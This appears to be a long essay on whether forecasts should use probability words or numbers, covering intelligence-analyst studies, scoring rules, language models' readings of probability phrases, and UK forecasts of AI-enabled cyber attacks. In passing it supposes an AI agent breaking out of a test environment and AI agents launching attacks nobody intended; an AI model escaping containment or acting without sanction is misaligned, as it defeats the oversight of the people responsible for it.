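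A scale that follows ordinary usage is also imprecise at the extremes. If "very likely" starts at 75%, a writer needs another expression for 97%, and most people do not have one ready. The Canadian analysts, for example, made no real distinction between "very likely" and "almost certainly". Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving certain terms for the ends of the scale, perhaps for ranges as narrow as 0–1%, but readers would have to learn them. Writing the number is easier, and even intelligence staff can get used to it. Alan Barnes, who introduced numbers in the Canadian unit, reported that people paid more attention to the judgements themselves once the unit had overcome its early objections.

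### Do numbers make decision-makers bolder?

Officials have long worried that numerical probabilities would make guesses look like measurements, leading ministers and generals to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this the "illusions of rigor" argument and test three versions of it: that numbers increase support for action, make good plans look better and bad plans worse, and make people less willing to wait for more information.

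Their participants were 407 national security officials, mostly American officers at the rank of colonel or just below, and a larger group recruited online. They read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to support local forces in a counterinsurgency. Half saw every probability in words and half in percentages. In the middle version of the hostage story, analysts said either that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location or that there was a 65% chance they were there. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting.

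None of the three fears came true. Among online participants, numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points on average. Among the 208 officials who read all three stories, the fall was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The other 199 officials read only the middling hostage story. Their support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The group of 208 also supported that version of the rescue less when they saw numbers. The finding about officials therefore rests mainly on one story, though it appeared in two separate groups. Among officials, numbers had no reliable effect on support for the drone strike or the plan to support local forces.

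Friedman and colleagues interpret this as caution. There is a duller explanation, at least for part of the effect. They translated "likely" as 65%, but the British and Canadian analysts in Ho's study, and the public in Wintle's, took it to mean about 74%. An officer who reads the word that way sees better odds than one who reads "65%", and should be more willing to send in the troops. This fits the middling stories, where numbers had their largest effect online. It can't easily account for the pessimistic hostage story, where the analysts gave the location an "even chance" or 50%, which nearly everyone reads alike, and where online support still fell by 0.78. (The stories contained other probabilities as well, so even that comparison isn't clean.)

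Whether more caution is good depends on the plan, since a week spent gathering information can also get hostages killed. But the first experiment gives no reason to keep numbers out of a report for fear that they will push readers into action. Numbers did cause a problem in a second experiment, where officials had to produce the estimates themselves. Those who answered factual questions and made forecasts in percentages scored 13% worse than those who used words, largely because their answers were too extreme, according to a working paper by Friedman and colleagues. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports that two minutes of training improved judgements in a study of 1,894 security officials.

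### A small chance, or unlikely

Suppose two advisers both think there is a 20% chance that an AI agent will break out of a company's test environment this year. One tells the board there is "a small chance" of a breakout, and the other says a breakout is "unlikely". The board could take both phrases to mean the same number and still make different plans. Somebody who hears "a small chance" will probably ask what the company would do if it happened, while a board that hears "unlikely" may move on to the next item.

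Phrases that express probability have what Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call directionality. Positive phrases, such as "a small chance" or "some possibility", draw attention to the event and to reasons why it might happen, while negative phrases, such as "unlikely" or "doubtful", draw attention to its not happening. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help as when they read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Other participants had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

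A number has a direction too, usually a positive one. "A 20% chance that the stock will rise" mentions the rise, and an investor who thinks most stocks have far worse odds could take it as advice to buy. The writer can reverse the direction by saying instead that there is an 80% chance that the stock won't rise.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that forecasters whose predictions turned out badly kept more credibility if they had used numbers. Their studies covered only forecasts that had pointed the wrong way, so they did not show whether numbers help forecasters in general. Collins and Mandel added forecasts that pointed the right way. In their experiments, with 258 and then 601 participants, a financial adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave a low or high percentage. Participants bought the stock if the probability was high and did not buy it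 if the probability was low, then learned what the stock did. Afterwards they rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future.

When advisers gave a stock a low probability of rising and it rose anyway, those who had used a number seemed more credible than those who had said "unlikely", by nearly one standard deviation in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. When the stock fell, those who had said "unlikely" seemed more credible, by 0.8 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.5 in the second. The format made no difference for high probabilities, since "likely" and "75%" both suggest buying.

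Participants seem to have treated "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and praised or blamed the adviser for that advice. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out to be good, the forecast's accuracy did not further explain judgments of credibility. Participants also judged that words conveyed a recommendation better than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. In the second experiment, they read "unlikely" as 48% on average. Readers can apparently recognize the advice a word implies even when they can't say within 30 percentage points what probability it means.

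Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should give their forecasts in numbers and argue for their advice separately. This is sensible, especially for AI. A forecaster who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may only want to report that she gives it a 20% chance, yet a reader can take her to mean that there's nothing to prepare for. She also has an incentive to use the word, because if no catastrophe occurs, as she expects, she will look wiser than if she had given the number.

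The British yardstick has a version of this problem. If an assessment of an AI threat rises from 35% to 40%, the wording changes from "unlikely", a negative phrase that sounds reassuring, to "realistic possibility", a positive one that sounds like a warning. The American scale goes from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", which is a less abrupt change.

None of these experiments used people who read AI risk reports as part of their job. Friedman's officers come closest, because they make decisions under uncertainty for a living, but they read short scenarios about hostages and drones. An official who reads a long assessment of AI already has views on the subject, probably knows who wrote it and what they want, and may have several other assessments to read. The tests of remedies also left out the probabilities that matter most in such reports. They used only "likely" and "unlikely", with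 or without "very", so no participant had to interpret a bracketed figure such as 0.1%. It would not be hard to give several hundred officials the same assessment, with a "realistic possibility" of a disaster in half of the copies and a "40–50% chance" in the others, and ask how much money each would spend on preventing it.

### When a language model does the reading

Many people now get a forecast only after a language model has summarised it, and a model may also have drafted the original, so models need to use probability words the way people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a number for each of 11 phrases, ten times per phrase, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. Eleven of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.4-mini, 5.4-nano, 5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B), three were from Anthropic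 (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5), two were from Google (Gemma 4 in two sizes), and three were other small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B).

On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people do. Their numbers also agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The widest gap was at "possible", where the models averaged about 51% and people 37%. For the other phrases, the models' numbers were a little higher than people's. Averaged over each pair of opposites, the difference was five or six points for "unlikely" and "likely", three or four for "improbable" and "probable", and one or two for "very unlikely" and "very likely". The difference may be slightly larger for negative words, but Petridis and colleagues regard that as only suggestive.

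They warn that a patient who reads a model's statement that side effects are "unlikely" will assume a lower probability than the model would give for the word. That is true of some readers, but if the excess is spread about evenly over the pair, the models' figure for "unlikely" is a little over 20%, very close to the 22% that Wintle's participants gave. Mosteller and Youtz pooled their studies decades before these models existed. The human groups in the first table differ from one another by far more than five points, so the choice of human benchmark matters more here than the choice between a model and a person.

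The models vary widely in how consistently they use their own vocabulary. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano, Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral all did worse than a program that always answered 50, which would have been off by 25. Mistral's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

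Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its numbers more consistent, but no closer to the human ones. Sometimes the explanation led to a badly wrong number. GPT-5.4-nano once reasoned that "impossible" meant a 90% chance, and GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was assessing how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Larger models such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were consistent on almost every phrase, but their answers for "possible" varied when they had to explain them, perhaps because explaining led them to both of the meanings that divide people.

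These findings concern phrases on their own, but in a report each phrase is part of a claim, which affects how readers interpret it. Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues summarise, found that models assign a higher number to the same phrase when it describes a statement they otherwise treat as true, and that this effect is much larger than in people. A model that summarises a report on AI risk could therefore turn the author's "unlikely" into different numbers for different risks, depending on how plausible each risk seems from its training data.

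To study models as writers, Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 questions in mathematics, science and medicine and told them to express uncertainty in words. They then looked up the human value of each phrase in their table of 115. If the models use the phrases as people do, their correct answers should contain phrases with higher values than their wrong ones. Duan and colleagues tested this with the pair-counting measure of discrimination from the example of Ada and Ben, on which guessing scores half. The human values scored clearly better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than guessing for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

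One reason for the failures is that models tend to use "possible" when they are surer of an answer than a person using the word would be, which agrees with the higher number that Petridis and colleagues found. Duan and colleagues then calculated new values for each phrase from how often a model was right when it used that phrase, and these values predicted correct answers better. This works well for monitoring a model but is of little help to ordinary readers, who would need a separate list of values for every model and a new list after each update.

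The questions in that study had known answers, and the prompts gave the models a list of phrases to choose from. Neither group of researchers asked a model to summarise a forecast about the future and then checked what readers of the summary believed. Until somebody does, a summary should keep the author's figure. Suppose a summary turns a forecast of 30% into "unlikely", and a second model turns the word back into a number for a briefing. That number could be off by a few percentage points or by 25, and the official who reads the briefing will have no way to tell.

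## How much accuracy is lost by forecasting in words?

A forecaster who uses a word scale has to round her probability to one of the scale's ranges. This loses some accuracy even if every reader knows the official ranges, and we can calculate how much with a little algebra.

### The price of rounding

Suppose her best estimate is p, but the scale makes her report q. The squared gap will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. She expects the first result with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so her expected Brier score is

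p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) is the score she would expect from reporting p. It reflects how uncertain the event is, and no choice of wording can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting q instead.

On the American scale, a forecaster who believes 78% has to write "likely", which means 55–80%. A reader who knows only the range would do best to assume the middle, 67.5%. The gap is 10.5 points, so the loss is 0.105², or about 0.011, and the forecaster's expected score goes from 0.172 to 0.183. Most beliefs within the range are closer to the middle than 78% is. If they are spread evenly across it, the average loss is the square of the range's width, divided by 12, or about 0.005.

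Forecasting in words loses little accuracy unless the reader takes them to mean a probability far from the forecaster's. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean good odds. If he read the phrase as 60%, the loss was 0.09, about eight times the loss from rounding 78% to 67.5%.

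The Brier score is a poor guide to the importance of errors in small probabilities, though. On the British yardstick, 0.1% and 4% are both a "remote chance". If a forecaster believes 0.1% and her reader assumes 4%, the loss is only 0.039², or about 0.0015. Suppose the event is a cyberattack by AI agents that would cost a country $50 billion. The expected damage is $50 million at 0.1% and $2 billion at 4%, forty times as much. A defence that costs $500 million and would certainly prevent the attack is worth buying at 4% and far too expensive at 0.1%. The same defence is worth buying at both 67.5% and 78%.

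A logarithmic score penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for each forecast is −ln(r), where r is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the attack takes place, a forecaster who said 4% gets a penalty of 3.2, one who said 0.1% gets 6.9, and one who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, the first two penalties would be close, at 0.92 and 1.00. The table shows the expected loss under each rule from reporting the wrong figure.

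| Best estimate | Reported as | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 67.5% | 0.0110 | 0.027 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.0015 | 0.036 |
| 4% | 0.1% | 0.0015 | 0.109 |

The Brier score penalizes the mistake about the small probability a seventh as much as the mistake about the large one. The logarithmic score penalizes it more, particularly when the forecaster understates the risk. Neither score depends on the $50 billion, and both can be calculated only once outcomes are known. About four of 100 independent risks of 4% each would come true. With 100 independent risks of 0.1% each, there is a 90% chance that none would, so it could take a very long record to show which forecaster had been right.

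All this assumes that p is the best estimate. If a forecaster says 78% about events that happen only 65% of the time, rounding her forecast down to 67.5% improves her score. People who defend vague language in foreign policy often argue that the subject is too complicated for fine distinctions, so the extra digits are noise or overconfidence, but algebra can't settle whether they are right.

### A test on 888,328 forecasts

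Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested the argument with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In the data, 1,832 volunteers gave percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

The researchers rounded every forecast to the middle of its range on a coarser scale, then scored it again. They tried the seven ranges of the official American list and an older list of seven equal ranges. They also tried three ranges, to imitate analysts who write only "low", "moderate" or "high confidence", and two ranges, to imitate phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. The table shows how much rounding worsened the Brier score on the average question, with the figure for the median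 question in brackets.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Official US list | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 12% (7%) | 31% (22%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 6% (4%) | 15% (10%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 18% (11%) | 49% (30%) |
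| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40% (10%) | 236% (55%) | 562% (142%) |

Most forecasters lost very little accuracy by using the official list. A loss of 0.7% on a score of 0.153 is about 0.001, a tenth of the loss in the 78% example. The losses were consistent, as Friedman and colleagues stress, but an agency whose analysts have ordinary skill would gain much more accuracy by moving from "we assess" to the seven official terms than by moving from those terms to percentages.

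The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost far more. The percentages in their row are so large partly because their original scores were so good. Someone who correctly gives an event a 98% chance has an expected score of about 0.02. The two-range scale changes her forecast to 75% and raises her expected score to 0.07, nearly four times as much, although the absolute loss is only 0.05.

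The official list did much better than equal ranges for these forecasters because its ranges are narrow at the ends. A forecast of 1% becomes 3% on the official list and about 7% with seven equal ranges. Dhami's advice to make all ranges equally wide would therefore hurt the best forecasters most, unless the scale had many more ranges.

The superforecasters' losses came mostly from near-certain forecasts. Rounding to seven equal ranges worsened their scores by an average of 86% in the top and bottom ranges, 16% in the next two, 7% in the two after that, and 2% around even odds. For forecasters as a whole, the average loss was between 1% and 4% in every range, though the median question's score improved slightly in the top and bottom ranges. With the logarithmic score, that improvement was larger, at 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently overconfident near 0% and 100%, and rounding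 limited the harm to their scores. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, which fits the superforecasters' results better than everyone else's.

Even the superforecasters' results can't show whether people can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. Nearly a fifth of the tournament's forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. A single miss at either figure would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so the researchers changed those forecasts to 1% and 99% before applying it.

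When forecasters could choose any percentage, they used multiples of ten for about half their forecasts and other multiples of five for another quarter. For each question, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal ranges to which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average was about six, but for 42% of the questions it was more than seven. In the same analysis for individuals, the average superforecaster needed about 11, roughly equivalent to rounding to the nearest ten percentage points. These figures probably understate people's abilities, because detecting a small loss takes many forecasts, and forecasters who answered more questions also appeared to need finer scales.

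Once the researchers accounted for general forecasting skill, neither numeracy nor education predicted how fine a scale someone could use. An hour of training in probability helped, and so did working in a team. The project had assigned both at random, so they probably caused the improvement and weren't just signs of a keen forecaster.

No one in this study forecast in words. The rounding assumes that readers know the official range for each word and pick its middle, but the people in Wintle and colleagues' experiment often did neither. The 0.7% is therefore the loss under the most favourable conditions for a word scale.

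### Canadian analysts and their hidden numbers

In the Canadian unit where Alan Barnes introduced numerical probabilities, analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely" or "almost certain" in their reports. In the internal versions, they put a number beside each phrase, in these cases 1/10 and 9/10, chosen from nine values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of ten. The finished reports left the numbers out, so officials received the forecasts in words. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) uses the internal numbers to score 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011.

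The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and they scored 0.94 on the pair-counting measure of discrimination, where guessing scores 0.5. Their Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down in the same way as Ada's and Ben's. Someone who forecast the events' overall rate of occurrence every time would have scored 0.240. Separating events that happened from events that didn't improved the analysts' score by 0.182, and imperfect calibration worsened it by 0.016.

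Like Ben, they were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes looked for a formula that would correct this and settled on

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where f is the analyst's probability, t is the corrected one, and a controls how far the correction pushes it towards 0 or 1. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. They then moved each corrected figure to the nearest of the unit's nine values, so that 25% became 10%, 75% became 90%, and 90% became 100%. This cut the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They fitted the correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. The last step is also dangerous. An analyst who follows it will sooner or later say 100% about something that doesn't happen, and a reader who relied on her certainty could have made no preparation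 for that.

These analysts lost more accuracy by being too cautious than by using a coarse scale. They discriminated extremely well with only nine values, but poor calibration alone accounted for a loss of 0.016, more than the loss from rounding in the 78% example. They were most underconfident about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) that agencies may be making this worse by warning analysts against overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence.

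The analysts chose what to forecast, so the score may partly reflect easy questions. They also left about 16% of their forecasts without numbers because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts were unusable, mostly because nobody could say clearly whether the event had happened. When Mandel and Barnes counted every "could" and "might" as 50%, the score rose only to 0.097.

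In a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) returned to the objection that easy questions explained the analysts' success. This time they took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and translated the probability words into numbers themselves. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Forecasts highlighted in the reports as key judgements did as well as the rest, and the forecasts closest to certainty, which should have been the easiest, discriminated less well than the others. Neither result would be expected if the objection were right.

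But they could translate only 2,013 of the forecasts, because the other 1,609 (44%) were too vague. This is a much larger loss than anything in the tournament table. A reader who takes "might" as 50% gets a squared gap of 0.25 whatever happens, while the numbered forecasts in the earlier study averaged 0.074. Some of those analysts may have written "might" because they had no idea, in which case the word lost no accuracy. But that is hard to believe of nearly half the forecasts, given how good the analysts were at the rest.

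The other large loss occurs when someone reads the report. Using the data from both studies, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that accuracy falls substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the probability words. The analysts forecast just as well when they had not assigned numbers, but readers could not reliably recover their judgements from the words. Mandel and Irwin therefore recommend printing the numbers.

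### Forty-one reports against a prediction market

A comparison inside the American intelligence agencies seems at first to show a much bigger advantage for numbers. For several years, the agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts traded on questions about world events and the price served as a probability. Stastny and Lehner turned statements from 41 intelligence reports, dated 2012 to 2014, into 99 questions and put them to the market. The market's probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.302 on average, and the probabilities in the reports differed by 0.416.

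The reports didn't contain probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts who had not worked on them to read each one and estimate the probability it implied for each question. The method comes from *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, whose examples include a prediction that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of joining the Assembly of Experts. It lets people write reports as they normally do, but the score then depends on the reader as well as on the report. The five analysts often disagreed about what a report meant. Eighty-three of the questions had at least two readings, and for 22 of them the readings differed by 50 percentage points or more. If two people read the same passage as 30% and 80%, at least one of them is 25 points or more away from what the writers believed.

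Before opening a report, each reader also gave a personal forecast on the question. After reading the report, each estimated what it implied and then gave an updated personal forecast. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalyzed the data and calculated Brier scores for all of these.

| Source of the probability | Brier score |
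|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted by readers for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, the analysts forecast about as accurately as the market, although each worked alone. So the market's lead over the reports is weak evidence that pooling many people's views made its forecasts more accurate. After reading the reports, the analysts did slightly better than the market, though this could be chance. If the reports were as poor as their inferred scores suggest, it is odd that the analysts forecast so well just after reading them.

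Mandel thinks the readers couldn't put their own views aside. Their readings of the reports correlated with their earlier personal forecasts at 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some correlation would appear even if they had read perfectly, because they and the reports' authors were forecasting the same events. But making their own forecasts first made it harder for readers to set their views aside, because someone who has just written down 70% for a question will find it hard to read a vague paragraph on the same subject without thinking of 70%.

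The market also differed from the reports in ways unrelated to wording. Traders chose which questions to answer and when, and they learned how their forecasts turned out. They were volunteers, so they probably liked making numerical forecasts and may have been unusually good at it. Report writers covered the topics their agencies needed, usually to a deadline. The market also had newer information, although it kept a clear lead even after the readers adjusted for later events. The 0.114 therefore combines the effects of vague wording, the readers' guesswork, and the methods and people behind the forecasts, and the study cannot separate them.

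Mandel suggests a cleaner test in which analysts would all answer the same questions, some with the seven official terms and others with numbers from the start. Researchers would then convert the words into numbers, using what either the analysts or typical readers take them to mean. The agencies would have to arrange this themselves, and they have shown little interest in the forecasting projects they already had. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found through interviews that finished intelligence reports cited the market, which has since closed, and a related forecasting programme only about twice a year.

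### From eleven weeks to ten years

On average, the tournament forecasters made their predictions 76 days before a question closed. Many questions about AI concern the next five or ten years, and some concern events that have never happened.

Percentages can be useful even for forecasting events that have never happened before. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some thinkers deny that unique events can have probabilities, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on which group of similar events one compares it with. Forecasters gained from precision on elections and nuclear tests, which are also one-off events. Friedman and colleagues found that the gains were not concentrated in any region or topic, and that results were broadly similar for forecasts made long before a question closed and shortly before. The Canadian analysts did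 as well on forecasts that took more than six months to resolve as on shorter ones. These findings suggest that percentages are worth having for a question such as whether OpenAI will publish an 80% success rate by the end of 2027. That question has a deadline, a rule for settling it, and a past trend to start from.

This evidence suggests much less about 2035. None of these studies followed forecasts for several years, and Friedman and colleagues say their study can't support conclusions about forecasts that long. In an earlier study by Tetlock, 284 experts answered questions that looked up to 20 years ahead, and they struggled to do better than guessing as the horizon approached three to five years. Tournament forecasters also found out within months whether they had been right, whereas someone who forecasts the arrival of fully automated AI research may wait a decade and will learn little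 from a single answer.

Whether a number is more accurate than a word on a distant question depends on how noisy the number is. Suppose a forecaster would say 78% today, 64% next week and 70% the week after, all on the same evidence. If her figures typically miss what the evidence supports by about 7 percentage points, the noise adds 0.005 to her Brier score on average. Replacing every probability in the "likely" range with the range's midpoint, 67.5%, adds the same amount. If her figures were noisier than that, the word would be more accurate, as long as her readers took it to mean 67.5%. Noise of more than 7 points seems quite likely for events ten years away. She could also round her number to "about 70%", which removes most of the false detail and avoids the misreading that Mandel and Irwin found.

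Very small probabilities are a harder case. Suppose two experts both call an AI catastrophe before 2040 a "remote chance", but one means 0.1% and the other 4%. The tournament provides no evidence that anyone can reliably tell such probabilities apart, so neither figure deserves much trust. But a government deciding whether to pay for the $500 million defence still needs to know that its advisers' estimates differ by a factor of 40, and it won't find out if both write "remote chance".

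## What can be learned from AI forecasts made in words?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two forecasts of how AI will change cyber attacks that readers can now check, at least in part. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both use the British yardstick, which gives every probability word an official range, so they should be among the easiest forecasts in words to check.

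The table shows seven judgements from the two assessments. Together they use every term on the yardstick except "highly unlikely", which appears in neither assessment.

| Published | Judgement | Term and range | Period | Clear enough to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | closed January 2026 | no |
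| January 2024 | Better access for attackers, thanks to AI, will contribute to the ransomware threat | likely: about 55–75% | closed January 2026 | barely, since any contribution counts |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in cyber operations will appear before 2025 | unlikely: about 25–35% | closed December 2024 | partly, but "advanced" is vague |
| May 2025 | AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of attack | highly likely: about 80–90% | open | only the part about new kinds of attack |
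| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag | realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | open | no |
| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | unlikely: about 25–35% | open | nearly |
| May 2025 | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | open | yes, but it could hardly come true |

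Even the deadlines are imprecise. The 2025 assessment covers the period "to 2027", which could end on the first day of 2027 or the last. The 2024 judgements also assume no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the NCSC defined as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. If one of those judgements had proved badly wrong, the NCSC could have argued that such a breakthrough had occurred.

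### More attacks, or more attacks because of AI

To check whether AI increased the volume and impact of attacks, someone would have to know how many attacks there would have been without it. The NCSC suggested a simpler test in 2024, writing that a growing number of operations, with more complexity and impact, would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively.

This test gives contradictory results when applied to the NCSC's own figures. The NCSC calls an incident nationally significant if, for example, it has a serious impact on a large organisation or puts essential services at considerable risk, according to Insurance Times. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports 89 such incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*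 (2026) reports only 80 in the year to August 2026. The judgement looks right if the count ends in August 2025 but doubtful if it includes the following year. Neither result reveals much about AI, because international tension could explain the rise, and without AI there might have been 50 incidents in the last year rather than 80.

The NCSC may also have changed how it counts incidents. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, called the number of incidents "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. At the previous year's rate, the NCSC would have dealt with almost 120 nationally significant incidents between September and the start of April, about 50% more than it later reported for the full year. Horne may instead have been talking about incidents of every kind, and anyone grading the forecast would need to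 know whether the counting changed.

The 2024 assessment also rates how much AI would help attackers, using a second word scale: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. None of these terms has a number attached, and a reader who sees a single entry may not guess that "moderate uplift" is less than "uplift". One entry, "realistic possibility of uplift", gives a probability in a table that is supposed to show the size of the uplift.

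The order of the entries is more useful than the words. The NCSC expected AI to help most with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and least with moving around inside a network after breaking in. It expected organised criminals to get only "minimal uplift" in making malware and other tools. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that they most often used AI for offensive tools. About two-thirds had used it to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This is only weak evidence against the NCSC's order, because how often criminals ask for malware is different from how much the answers help them, and criminals who only want a convincing email can get one from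 almost any model.

### Old techniques and new ones

The claim about existing techniques has done better. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote, without any probability word, that the threat to 2025 came from the "evolution and enhancement" of what attackers already did. In May 2025 it gave a similar claim a probability of about 80–90% for the period to 2027. Its review that October found that AI had mostly improved existing techniques. According to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), an article by the technology trade association techUK, the NCSC's 2026 review reported that none of the AI use it had seen in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

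So far, this part of the judgement is right. But the NCSC is assessing its own forecast, and few developments would count as "a new class of attack". A tool that finds unknown flaws in an afternoon could change what defenders have to do without being one. In the same 2025 assessment, the NCSC warns that "technical surprise is likely", which means a probability of about 55–75% on the yardstick. It doesn't explain how a surprise would differ from a new kind of attack, or who would have to be surprised.

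There is less evidence for the judgement that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The reviews are consistent with it, but a state that had developed such uses would have hidden them. Secrecy also makes it hard to check another judgement from 2024, that there was a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware to train an AI model to evade security filters. Whether they had enough is a clear question of fact, but only an intelligence agency could answer it.

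The best-defined forecast published that day came from the National Crime Agency, which said in the NCSC press release that another method of cyber crime was unlikely to replace ransomware in 2024. This names the event and the year. Horne said in April 2026 that ransomware was still the most prevalent threat to most firms, so nothing seems to have replaced it. If "unlikely" meant 30%, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.09.

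### Attacks without a human

The judgement about fully automated attacks is probably the most informative of the seven, because it concerns a fairly definite event whose likelihood experts could reasonably have disagreed about. The NCSC gave it a probability of about 25–35%, but stated flatly in the next sentence that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". A 30% chance of full automation implies about a 30% chance that they would not need to.

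AI systems have since improved quickly at this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Between May 2025 and the end of 2027, tasks would get about 16 times longer at the slower rate and about 110 times longer at the faster one. It is unclear whether the NCSC meant the start or the end of 2027, and at the faster rate tasks would get nearly six times longer between those two dates.

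Success on a test suite may not carry over to a defended network, and AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure. But Anthropic's study of banned accounts also found that attacks were becoming more autonomous. Together, these findings suggest that 25–35% is too low for the end of 2027, though it may have been reasonable in May 2025.

A grader would still have to decide whether an attack counts as "fully automated" if a person picks the target and AI does the rest. It is also unclear whether the judgement covers an attack that AI agents might launch without anyone wanting them to, because the NCSC was writing about the tools that human attackers would have. The British government has since committed £40 million to a unit that will monitor uncontrolled AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

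If everyone agreed that such an attack had happened, a forecast of 30% would have a squared gap of 0.49. But one miss would not show that the NCSC's analysts were badly calibrated.

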